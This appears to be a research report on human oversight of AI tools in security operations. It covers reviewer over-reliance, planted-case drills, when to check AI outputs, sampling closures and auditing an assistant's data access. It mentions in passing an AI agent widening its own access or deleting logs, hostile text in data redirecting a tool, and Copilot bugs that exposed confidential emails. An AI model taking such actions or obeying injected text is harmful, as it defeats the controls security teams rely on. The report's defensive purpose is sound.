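Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice has the most experimental support. Liu and Gao cite research showing that people who do this rely less on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues used this order in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. When an AI gave wrong advice on the easier tasks, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%, according to the researchers' model.

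These rates are much lower than the 46% in the phishing trial, but the tasks were very different and no group saw the advice first. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower still, apparently because they include trials in which the advice was right. The paper also reports that people rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but the counts suggest that this includes people who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change their answer.

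Judging first may also make people too attached to their own answer. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after accounting for whether the AI was right.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with clinicians, found no gain in overall accuracy from judging before seeing the AI's advice. Clinicians who used the AI as a first opinion scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher, but the difference between the two AI groups was not significant. Judging first therefore seems useful mainly as protection against wrong advice and is unlikely to improve every decision.

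The next three steps have indirect support. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. A tool that links each claim to the log entry behind it should therefore make people more likely to do steps 2 and 3. The main evidence for rerunning searches is that the agents Tsegai and colleagues tested treated empty results as signs of safety.

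Recording a reason is meant to make the analyst feel responsible for the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists greater accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed for other kinds of automation, but says such measures depend heavily on the task and setting. Even if the record changes no decisions, it gives the team data they would otherwise lack.

### Explanations and second models

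Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources so they could check them. Others doubted this would help. One engineer pointed out that a model can give persuasive reasoning for a wrong answer, and an analyst warned that its citations are not always reliable.

Evidence from security work gives little reason to rely on explanations alone. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that when Nyre-Yu and colleagues studied a tool that explained its decisions to security analysts, the tool got limited use and did not improve the analysts' accuracy. Bono's Aware group could read the agent's reasoning and still missed nearly half of the attacks behind false assurances. The reasoning was in a separate file, so it is unclear how many analysts opened it.

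Telling people how reliable a tool is may not solve the problem either. The Aware group knew that about one in twenty "not malicious" verdicts was wrong, but had no way to know which. A team can use an average error rate to decide how much to check, but it doesn't help an analyst judge a particular email.

Explanations work best when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Liu and Gao cite research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. For example, an analyst who is told only that "the sender's domain is legitimate" has to trust the model, but can test the claim in seconds if the domain's registration record is shown next to the email.

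Some practitioners suggested having a second model check the first. One described a set-up in which one agent points out another's mistakes. This can help, but models that read the same incomplete evidence can make the same mistake, as AIDA's three agents did.

A second model is more useful if it runs its own searches and tests specific claims against the logs. In the backup example, it could compare the size and destination of the transfer with the backup system's record. Disagreement between the models is a good reason to send the alert to a person, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right, especially if both models come from the same developer.

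### Measuring reviewers with planted cases

A team can use Bono's method to find out how well its own reviewers catch mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions periodic tests of employees and "reliance drills" as ways to monitor over-reliance. A drill could work like this:

1. Take attacks that the team has already resolved and update details such as dates and computer names. Attach a false "benign" verdict with reasoning from a similar harmless alert.
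2. Add harmless alerts with false "malicious" verdicts. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging everything.
3. Show half of the planted cases with a verdict and half without, choosing at random. The difference shows how much the verdict affects reviewers. Without this comparison, a high miss rate might only mean that the cases were difficult.
4. Reveal each planted case soon after the reviewer decides, and before anyone isolates a computer or disables an account because of it.

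A team would need about 40 planted attacks with a verdict and 40 without to reliably detect a difference as large as the one in Bono's trial (46% against 17%). At four attacks a week, this would take 20 weeks. A reviewer who catches all of the first 30 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 10%. The results are therefore better for judging the checking process than for ranking individual analysts.

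Regularly planting cases may also keep reviewers alert when real missed attacks are very rare, because it gives them something to find. But reviewers who expect planted cases may work more carefully than they otherwise would.

The planted mistakes should resemble the tool's real ones. Bono kept details that obviously conflicted with the email out of the false reasoning, so his trial measured how people respond to plausible but general reassurance. Real errors can be more specific, like the subdomain that the Companion invented. A team could collect such errors and use them in later drills.

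### Do analysts lose the skill to check?

Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the argument that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and takes away the practice that keeps them good at it. One analyst in the interview study compared the risk to losing the ability to read a paper map and feared a generation of analysts who could not work without language models.

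*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known measurement, from a study of doctors who examined patients' bowels for precancerous growths. The share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI assistance. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain some of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later trial in Norway, notes that evidence on how these skills change over time is still scarce.

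Bono's trial is weak evidence that recent practice matters for security analysts too. Those with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more attacks than the others. Bono suggests this is because junior analysts spend more of their time on reported phishing emails. If he is right, years in the job do not make up for less practice at the task.

Some of the practitioners argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought the tools help junior analysts most. But a junior analyst who starts every investigation from an AI verdict may never get the practice needed to question one.

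Blind checks could also help with this, because analysts work through those cases unaided. A team could set aside a few alerts per analyst each week and compare accuracy on them over several months to see whether skills were declining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that making people work without AI gives up some of its benefits and goes against their incentives. Analysts with a long queue would probably skip such exercises unless managers counted them as part of the job.

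## Which recommendations need a person's check before they take effect?

A person should check an AI tool's output before it takes effect if a mistake would be hard to undo, affect many people or systems, or go unnoticed. Most other outputs can take effect first, with a person checking a sample later. Some practitioners would check far more than this and others far less, and both have good arguments.

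### Checking everything

The case for checking every recommendation is that a single missed attack can become a breach. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on alert triage by cooperating AI agents, cites IBM's 2025 figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. If the team wrongly closes the first alert, the attacker may have months to work. Ten minutes of an analyst's time is little by comparison. Reviewers are imperfect, but in Bono's trial they caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had called harmless, even though they could see its verdict.

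In the paper's other example, the 2013 breach at the US retailer Target, security products raised alerts about the intrusion, but these were lost among all the others. A rule that people must check everything fails when there is too much to check. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, 0.01% of which were true attacks. At ten minutes per alert, even the quietest day would require 500 analysts.

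When reviewers face large volumes of recommendations, they tend to approve whatever arrives. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues that someone who reviews 10 outputs a day can read closely and push back, but someone who faces 100,000 cannot. That is an opinion, but software development offers some data. Before Anthropic switched its individual and team plans to an automatic mode, its programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users gradually stop paying attention to what they approve, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that they approve 97% of these requests.

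The 97% proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with the classifier, and programmers are not SOC analysts, so the exact figures may not apply to security teams. Still, tired or habituated reviewers would be expected to show this kind of decline within a session.

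Even an attentive reviewer can do harm by overruling a correct verdict. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which detectors flag events and a person reviews some of the flags. The system acts on every flag that the person confirms or does not review. The reviewer recognises 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms.

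As the share of flags that a person reviews rises from 12% to 100%, the chance of acting on a harmless event falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the chance of stopping an attack also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because when every flag is reviewed, the reviewer dismisses one in ten of the attacks that the detectors caught.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result follows from the model's assumption that a person sees only flagged events. That person can remove detections but never add any. The result is therefore not evidence against having a person review closures, since that review can only add detections.

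In Aljumaily and colleagues' equations, detection and false alarms both fall linearly as the share of flags reviewed rises, so for any fixed set of costs the best choice is to review either all flags or none. This contradicts their conclusion that the best share lies somewhere in between. Reviewing only some flags is better only if the team can choose which ones to review.

### Letting the AI close harmless cases

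Many alerts correctly detect harmless activity. In the SOC with up to 134,000 alerts a day, 49% of alerts were accurate detections of activity with a legitimate business reason. A tool that reliably closes such alerts gives analysts more time for the rest.

The best evidence that this can work comes from the security company Sophos. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a conventional machine-learning classifier that learns from analysts' past decisions. Its most useful input is how often analysts have investigated the same type of alert at the same customer. The system closes an alert when it predicts that an analyst would almost certainly dismiss it. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36%.

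Sophos estimated that rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that the system would have closed. It works out to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. Usually the same incident also set off other alerts, which the system kept open. Turcotte and colleagues report two exceptions, both caused by the system learning from alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

*Carbon Filter* (2024) describes another system in commercial use, which groups alerts by the commands that triggered them. The system removes 82% of false alerts and misclassifies at most 0.1% of malicious ones.

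The main objection is that staff get no sign that an alert was wrongly closed, so a tool can get worse without anyone realising. Sophos learned of its two missed incidents from later reports, and may have missed others that nobody reported. Both companies also measured their own products, neither of which is a language-model agent. Their low error rates are therefore weak evidence about the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested. The best agent they tested before building their own system missed 40% of attack alerts.

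In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) show how a perfect record can mislead. Their system, developed at Baidu and East China Normal University, has a language model write and revise its own triage instructions for one type of alert. The model may close alerts only if it catches every threat among 100 past alerts when following those instructions. If no version of the instructions passes, people handle all the alerts.

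The system passed this test for all four types of alert in the study. On 150 later alerts of each type, it again caught every threat for three types. For the fourth, alerts about suspicious programs running on a computer, it caught only 80.7% of threats on average, missing about 12 of 60.

The perfect score was partly the result of testing the system on the same 100 alerts it had used to revise its instructions. The later alerts may also have been different. Avoiding misses also meant leaving many harmless alerts open. The published accuracy figures imply that on later alerts the system closed only about a third of the harmless phishing reports and just under half of the harmless alerts about password theft.

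Chen and colleagues therefore have people check a sample of the closures after deployment. If the reviewers find even one missed threat, the system rewrites its instructions using recent alerts.

### Setting the check by consequence

Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that an AI agent's authority should narrow as the consequences of its actions grow. The agent can gather evidence or isolate a single computer with little or no approval. It needs explicit approval for actions that are harder to reverse, reach further or change who has access to what, and there are some actions it should never be able to take.

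His main reason is that detecting an attack early achieves little if the response has to wait for approval. He suggests that business leaders decide which processes can tolerate immediate action and accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of those actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand.

People may also make better approval decisions when they have fewer to make. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The gap suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

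Some frameworks divide this approach into levels. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) propose five, from fully manual to fully autonomous, in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*. Each level has a role for people and a threshold of trust that the AI must meet, and the right level depends on how complex and critical the task is. They illustrated the framework with an AI assistant in a simulated network. Thoughtworks describes four stages. At the third, people approve or reject an agent's proposals, and at the fourth they set policy and review results weekly or monthly.

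Levels are a convenient way to record what a tool may do, but a team cannot set a sensible threshold of trust without measuring how often the tool is wrong. For closures, the team can measure this only if somebody reopens some of them.

Judging recommendations by their consequences also works poorly for alert closures. Closing an alert seems the safest action an agent can take because an analyst can reopen it in seconds, but that helps only if someone looks at it again. A wrongly closed alert doesn't prompt anyone to call the help desk, as a laptop that stops working would.

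Small actions can also add up. An agent allowed to isolate a laptop without approval could isolate 500 in a morning, so its permission needs to limit how many actions it can take as well as which kinds.

### A rule for when a check is worth making

All three positions depend on the same few quantities. A check is worth making when

**p × c × H > t + (1 − p) × v × K**

where:

- p is the chance that the AI's output is wrong
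- c is the chance that the reviewer catches the error
- H is the harm avoided by catching it
- t is the cost of the reviewer's time
- v is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct output
- K is the harm that this does

The costs must be in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time. If an action has to wait for the check, the right-hand side should also include the cost of the delay.

Suppose 2% of the laptop isolations an agent recommends are mistakes, a reviewer would catch half of them, and each mistake that takes effect stops one user from working for an hour. Checking each recommendation first saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes of work, which is less time than it takes to read the alert. If the machine is a server that 200 people need for their work, the same check saves an average of 120 minutes across all of them.

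Under this rule, fewer checks are worthwhile when reviewers are worse. Before a team stops checking for that reason, it should try to raise c, for instance by hiding the verdict or putting the evidence next to each claim.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a simpler rule for deciding between escalation and closure. Their tool escalates an alert when the probability that it is malicious is at least

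**C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)**

where C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A tool that closes everything it considers less than 50% likely to be malicious would be far too lax.

This version assumes the analyst recognises every attack the tool escalates. If the analyst recognises only 54%, the threshold rises to about 16%. It also needs accurate probabilities, meaning that about one in ten alerts rated 10% is malicious. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the rule only in a simulation with conventional classifiers, whose probabilities they could correct against known answers. A language model's stated confidence may be much less reliable. Tsegai and colleagues describe an agent that labelled a routine email login as an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95.

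### What checking achieves on 1,000 reported emails

Bono's trial provides enough figures to test the rule on a realistic queue. Suppose staff report 1,000 suspicious emails, and 12% of them, or 120, are malicious. The agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It flags 120 emails, 96 of them attacks, and closes the other 880, including 24 attacks.

Analysts could review the 880 closures with or without the agent's verdicts. The table uses the rates of the trial's Aware group for reviews with the verdicts and those of its control group for reviews without them.

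| Reviewing the 880 closures | With verdicts shown | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 26 hours | 35 hours |
| Attacks found, out of 24 | 13 | 20 |
| False alarms | 120 | 300 |
| Time per attack found | 2.0 hours | 1.8 hours |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed email does. If each false alarm takes another ten minutes of work, reviewing with verdicts is worthwhile when finding a missed attack saves more than about 3.6 hours. Blind review finds 7 more attacks, but finding each additional one takes about 5.6 hours of work, mostly because of the extra false alarms. Cleaning up after one stolen password can easily take longer than that. But many phishing emails steal nothing, and the person who reported the email was already suspicious of it.

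The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every closed email takes the trial's average time for a harmless one, which was 1.8 minutes with verdicts and 2.4 without.
- Analysts stay as attentive for 26 or 35 hours as they were in a trial that lasted under an hour.
- They miss real errors as often as the ones Bono planted.
- Blind reviewers do as well when about 3% of the emails are attacks as they did when the figure was 20%.

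An in-house team would probably raise fewer false alarms.

At the same rates, analysts who see the verdicts would spend about 5.6 hours on the 120 flagged emails. If the system needed their approval before quarantining an email, they would correct 11 of the 24 false alarms but also let 12 of the 96 real attacks through.

Because a quarantined email is easy to restore, a team could let these verdicts take effect at once and spend its time reviewing the closures instead. It would catch 109 of the 120 attacks if analysts saw the agent's verdicts, or 116 if they reviewed blind. A team that reviewed only the flagged emails and let its analysts overrule the agent would catch 84. However, reviewing only the flagged emails takes about a fifth of the time, and analysts still need to look at them to check whether anyone clicked a link. The trial was also too small to be sure that analysts release more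 attacks than harmless emails.

### What to check before, afterwards or never

The table applies the rule to the five kinds of output. A long approval queue lowers c for all of them, so few of them should need a check before they take effect.

| Output | Can someone undo it? | How much does it affect? | Will anyone look again? | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: "malicious", passed to an analyst | Yes | One alert | Yes, the analyst | Afterwards, during the investigation |
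| Summary: for an analyst who has the logs | Yes | One case | Usually | Afterwards, by sample |
| Summary: for managers, customers or regulators | Hard to retract | Many readers | Rarely | Before |
| Code or query: a search that only reads logs | Yes | One investigation | Rarely, if it comes back empty | Afterwards, by sample |
| Code or query: a change to a system or detection rule | Yes, if someone notices a fault | Every later event it applies to | Rarely | Before |
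| Proposed action | Nothing has happened yet | Varies | Yes, the person who decides | Before |
| Action taken: isolating one laptop | Yes, quickly | One user | Yes, the user will complain | Afterwards, by sample, with a daily limit |
| Action taken: disabling an administrator's account or isolating a shared server | Partly | Many people | Yes, but after the disruption | Before |
| Action taken: closing a common type of alert | Only if someone finds the mistake | One alert, or a whole attack | No | Afterwards, by sample |
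| Action taken: closing a rare, severe type of alert | Only if someone finds the mistake | Possibly the whole organisation | No | Before |
| Action taken: deleting logs or backups, or widening its own access | Often not | The whole organisation | Too late to help | Forbid |

An analyst should still rerun any search that came back empty before closing a severe alert on the strength of it.

Changes to detection rules deserve particular care. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that narrowing a rule changes it permanently, while triage deals only with the alerts the rule produces. If an AI tool suggests ignoring all alerts from a noisy backup account, one approval in effect closes every future alert about that account, including any that an attacker sets off.

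The entry for common alerts applies only once the team knows how the tool performs on them. Until then, people should make the decisions themselves and compare them with the tool's verdicts. The tool's permissions must also enforce the limits, because the model may not follow a written instruction.

### How many closures to sample

Suppose a team reopens n closures at random and finds no missed attacks. If m is the share of all closures that hide an attack, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives roughly

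**m ≈ 3/n**

The team can then be 95% confident that the true share is no higher than this. After 300 clean checks, the limit is 1%.

That limit holds only if reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they catch only a fraction c, the limit becomes 3/(nc). With the 54% from Bono's trial, 300 clean checks give a limit of about 1.9%. With the control group's 83%, the limit is 1.2%. Sampled closures should therefore go into the normal queue without the AI's verdict. The team can estimate c with planted cases.

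The closures also have to be new to the system. The Baidu system had a perfect record on 100 alerts, 40 of which were threats of the type it later struggled with. If those 40 had been a fresh random sample, the record would have suggested that the system missed at most about 7% of threats, but it went on to miss 19%.

How useful a sample is depends on how common missed attacks are. In the email example, 24 of the 880 closures hide an attack. Checking 300 closures with the agent's verdicts shown takes 9 hours. The team would almost certainly find at least one missed attack, and probably about four, so it would quickly learn that the agent's closures are unsafe.

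A clean sample is much weaker evidence when attacks are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the agent flagged 97 attacks and closed about 7,270 alerts. If a sample of 300 closures contains no attacks, the 1% limit still allows for 73 missed attacks among the rest, so the agent could be catching anywhere from 57% to 97% of attacks. The actual rate was about one missed attack in 2,500 closures. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 7,500 clean checks, more than the number of closures.

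A low miss rate can also add up to many missed attacks at a large organisation. In the data that Sophos used to develop its system, analysts had investigated 161,886 alerts over six months. A tool that missed 1.36% of that many alerts would wrongly close about 2,200. In a SOC with 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% are attacks, a tool that misses 3% of attack alerts would wrongly close one every two or three days.

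### Sampling for rare, severe cases

A random sample consists mostly of common cases, which are rarely the ones that worry a team most. Tsegai and colleagues' system, AIDA, closed 1,017 alerts in the main test, 99.3% of them correctly. The seven it closed by mistake included an alert about an intruder gaining administrator rights. A random sample of 300 closures would have had a 91% chance of including at least one of the seven mistakes, but only a 29% chance of including the administrator-rights alert.

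Sophos deals with this by sampling each type of alert separately, so that rare types are adequately represented. To calculate an overall rate from such a sample, a team has to weight each type by its number of closures, or the rare types will count for too much.

A smaller team could check every closure in a few severe categories before it takes effect and sample the rest afterwards. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 closures involve administrator accounts. A random sample of 300 would include about three of them, and the team would learn almost nothing from three clean results. Checking all 100 takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each. The team could then check a random sample of 200 from the other 9,900. If that sample came back clean and the reviewers recognised every attack, the team could estimate that at most about 1.5% of the 9,900 were missed attacks.

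The team should define the severe categories by facts that ordinary software can read from the alert, such as which account or machine it concerns. It should not use the AI tool's severity rating, because a tool that mistakes an attack for routine activity will probably rate it as minor.

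## What data can a security assistant reach, and how is that audited?

A security assistant can often read information that an intruder would want. Logs can contain passwords that people typed into the wrong box or included in a command, as well as records of who signed in, when and from where. Incident files contain copies of private emails. Reports on past attacks describe weaknesses that the organisation may not have fixed. A leak of these files can help somebody break in, so it can be more dangerous than an office assistant leaking a sales plan.

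Even a routine question can include such details. At eSentire, one of GPT-4's answers described a command that tried to log in as a particular user without a password. Singh and colleagues removed the user's name before publishing the answer.

An assistant's data reach is the union of four sets of data, so anything in at least one of them counts:

- what the tool's own account can read
- what the tool can read in the name of the person using it
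- what the tool has already copied into a search index, a saved conversation or its memory
- what its connectors return from other products

Blocking one route to data does not keep an assistant from reaching it by another. For example, a team might stop an assistant's account from reading a folder of penetration-test reports, in which hired experts describe how they broke in. The assistant can still repeat the reports' contents if its index holds an old copy, or if the person asking has permission to open the folder.

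### Acting as the user or holding a standing account

Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's security data, normally works with the permissions of the person using it. Microsoft's documentation describes two layers of permission. A Security Copilot role lets a person open the product, and owners can also change its settings, but these roles don't give access to security data. To reach that data through the assistant, a person needs the same role in the underlying product as they would need without it. For example, an analyst asking about incidents in Microsoft Sentinel, the company's SIEM, must also have a role such as Sentinel Reader.

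With this user-delegated access, a junior analyst cannot use the tool to read files they could not open themselves. But when an administrator uses it, the tool can read almost everything the administrator can, which is a problem if hostile text in that data changes what the tool does.

When an analyst shares a Security Copilot session by link, the product does not check whether the recipient has access to the data behind the answers. The recipient needs only the contributor role in the same organisation to read every prompt and answer in the session. Microsoft originally gave that role to everyone in an organisation by default. New customers get a narrower default, but older ones may still have the broad setting.

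A tool with standing access has its own permissions, which stay the same whoever is using it. An agent that sorts alerts overnight needs them because it has no user to act for. The tool can reach only what its account allows, even when an administrator is using it. If the account is broad, a junior analyst may be able to get answers from files they have no right to open.

An administrator can either create a dedicated identity for a Microsoft Security Copilot agent, with only the permissions it needs, or connect the agent to an existing user's account, in which case it inherits that user's access. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for the Phishing Triage Agent, which Bono tested.

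Running an agent under a person's account is usually the worst choice. The agent gets standing access to everything that person can reach for other work, and investigators may struggle to tell from the logs which of the two did something. But dedicated identities are available only for agents that Microsoft builds, and for other companies' agents, Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* tells administrators to assign an existing user account. A team can reduce both problems by creating a new user account for the agent and giving it only the permissions it needs.

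Microsoft also prevents even administrators from granting agents a few dangerous permissions, such as full control of all user accounts. This prevents some of the worst mistakes, but an agent can still have permission to read far more than its task requires.

### What office assistants have exposed

Office assistants can expose data without anyone breaking in. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, can search the emails, documents and chats that its user has permission to open. Suppose an employee shares a folder with the whole company so that one colleague can read it, then forgets about it. Nobody else opens the folder because nobody else knows it exists, but the assistant can find it and use its contents to answer another employee's ordinary question.

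The assistant has respected every permission in this case, but one of them was wrong. Microsoft therefore advises customers to set permissions correctly in services such as SharePoint, its file-sharing product, including those given to people outside the organisation. Detailed first-hand accounts of such incidents are rare, so it is hard to say how often they happen. Folders that people shared widely during an emergency are an obvious place for a security team to start looking.

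In a better-documented case from early 2026, a code error in the product let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled "Confidential" in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. It did so even where organisations had set a data loss prevention policy, a rule meant to stop Copilot from using anything with that label. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* says the fault was first spotted on 21 January. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026), customers reported it that day, and their labels and policies were set correctly.

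Knutsson reports in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. TechRepublic described the fix as still incomplete in mid-February. Knutsson dates the start of the fault to 21 January, but it may have begun earlier if customers reported it that day. Microsoft has not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

The consequences seem to have been limited. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, because Copilot was summarising users' own sent emails and drafts. A notice about the fault appeared on an IT support page of NHS England, which runs England's health service. NHS England said that only the people who wrote the emails could see them and that the fault had exposed no patient data, according to *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails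 of users* (Shrivastava, 2026), which relays a BBC report. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) adds that sent emails presumably included the messages people were replying to.

Still, the label was supposed to keep those emails out of the assistant entirely. Customers who had configured everything correctly had no protection against an error in Microsoft's code, and would have discovered it only by testing. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes another flaw, which could have let an attacker steal data from Copilot after a single click.

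### Breaches and missing access controls

Among organisations that had a breach of an AI model or application, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The figure comes from the Ponemon Institute's annual study of data breaches, which covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and analysed the results.

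The 92% covers only the organisations that had an AI-related breach. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), a vendor's summary of the study, reports that 21% of the organisations studied had one. That is about 126 organisations, of which about 116 lacked the controls. A year earlier, IBM (2025) reported that 13% had such a breach and 97% of those lacked controls.

Only 40% of organisations in the 2026 study used access controls on AI models and data, which leaves about 361 without them. If 116 of those had an AI-related breach, the other 245 were among the 476 organisations that did not. The controls were therefore missing at 92% of the organisations that had an AI-related breach and roughly 51% of those that did not.

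That gap is still large and suggests that access controls help. But the two questions may have defined the controls differently, and an organisation that has just had an AI breach is more likely to judge its controls inadequate. All 602 organisations had suffered some kind of breach, so the 21% is not the risk for a typical company. The figures cover AI systems of every kind, and IBM does not report security assistants separately.

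The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and misconfigured cloud services, at 27% each. Fewer than half of the organisations were actively securing the accounts that software and AI agents use. An audit should therefore examine accounts and connections as well as the model.

### The audit, step by step

1. List the tools, their accounts and their grants. Brockway, who writes for the security consultancy TrustedSec, warns that teams tend to discover AI tools rather than learn about them from the people who installed them. Brockway (2026), in *Inheriting the Receipts*, suggests looking for browser extensions, programming plug-ins and AI features inside products the organisation already pays for. For each tool, record all four parts of its reach and who is allowed to use it. In a Microsoft system, the command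 Export-MsIdAppConsentGrantReport produces a report of the permissions granted to every application, according to Merill, in *SecurityCopilotWorkspaces.ReadWrite.All*. Microsoft also lists each Security Copilot agent's identity, permissions and plugins, which is a good layout to copy for other tools.

2. Compare each grant with a task. Write down what the tool would be unable to do without it. "It might be useful" is not a task. The tool's logs can show which grants it has not used recently, but some permissions matter only in rare emergencies, so an analyst should review the list before anyone removes them.

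3. Search for marked documents as a low-privilege user. Put harmless test documents in places that a junior account should not be able to read, each containing a different invented word. Using an account that may read them, check that the tool can find them. Then switch to the junior account and ask for the invented words, for the subjects of the documents and for summaries of the folders. If a shared session shows the documents to someone who should not see them, record that too.

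4. Check what the tool stores and for how long. Saved conversations, uploaded files, search indexes and logs can all hold copies. Microsoft keeps data that Security Copilot retrieves from Microsoft 365 under Security Copilot's own retention policy, so a copy may outlast the original. To test for this, delete one of the marked documents and ask for it again a day later.

5. Check what the vendor receives. Find out which data leaves the organisation, where the vendor stores it, who can read it and whether the vendor trains models on it. These answers come mostly from contracts and documentation, because a customer can rarely test them.

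6. Remove the access that no task needs. Change the permission itself, not just the tool's instructions. Then repeat the search for marked documents and run some old alerts through the tool, to see whether its verdicts have got worse.

7. Repeat the audit after each product change. An older version of Microsoft's instructions for the Phishing Triage Agent said that it worked only with existing user accounts. Teams that set it up then may still be using a borrowed account, although they could now give it a dedicated identity.

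The third step needs repeated attempts, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. If a tool reveals a document in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing the leak. Over 29 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one leak is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%.

*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a similar test. An administrator sent an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" with a "Confidential" label, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. This was the intended behaviour, but it still revealed that the email existed, which could matter if the subject were an undisclosed breach.

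The January fault also affected the administrator's organisation, but the administrator did not notice at first. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence about later months. Teams should run this part of the audit on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and in every folder that might hold labelled material, because a vendor can change its code without the customer changing anything.

Teams also need to set up logging before an incident. Security Copilot sends audit records to Microsoft Purview, the company's compliance product, only if an administrator has turned this on. According to Microsoft, the general audit log then records details such as who asked a question and when, but not the text. To see prompts and answers, a team has to set up a separate part of Purview. Audit logs last 180 days by default, less than the 241 days IBM gave in 2025 as the time to identify and contain a breach.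 Unless a team extends that period, it could lose the earliest records before it knows it needs them.

Microsoft explains that investigators with the right records can check whether someone used a sensitive file in a Copilot prompt. It also provides Sentinel rules that raise alerts about unusual use of Security Copilot. However, a full record of prompts and answers also stores any passwords and personal details they contain, so it should be audited too.

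### A small example

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees uses an agent to sort the emails that staff report as suspicious. To get it working quickly, somebody connected it to a senior analyst's account. The audit finds the following.

| Access granted | Needed for the task | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 2,000 mailboxes | Reported emails, and a list of who else received them | The text of every other email |
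| Read two years of sign-in logs | The last 30 days, for people who received a reported email | Older logs and other people's records |
| Read the whole incident archive | Verdicts and reasons from past phishing cases | Penetration-test reports and all other cases |
| Search files shared with the whole company | Nothing | File search |
| Disable any user account | Nothing, because an analyst decides | The permission to disable accounts |
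| Send attachments to an outside malware service | A hash, a short code that identifies a file | Sending the attachments themselves |
| Keep conversations indefinitely | 90 days, for reviewing disputed verdicts | Older conversations |

The team moves the agent to its own account. If staff report 1,000 emails a month, the agent now reads the text of those 1,000 instead of everything in 2,000 mailboxes. The audit also finds a payroll folder shared with the whole company. Removing the agent's file search still leaves the folder open to every employee, so the team also has to correct the sharing.

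Some of these removals make threats easier to miss. An outside service can recognise a hash only if it has seen the same file before, so new malware will produce no match. An analyst may then need to inspect the attachment and decide whether it is safe to send to the service. An assistant limited to thirty days of sign-in logs will also miss an attacker who stole a password earlier.

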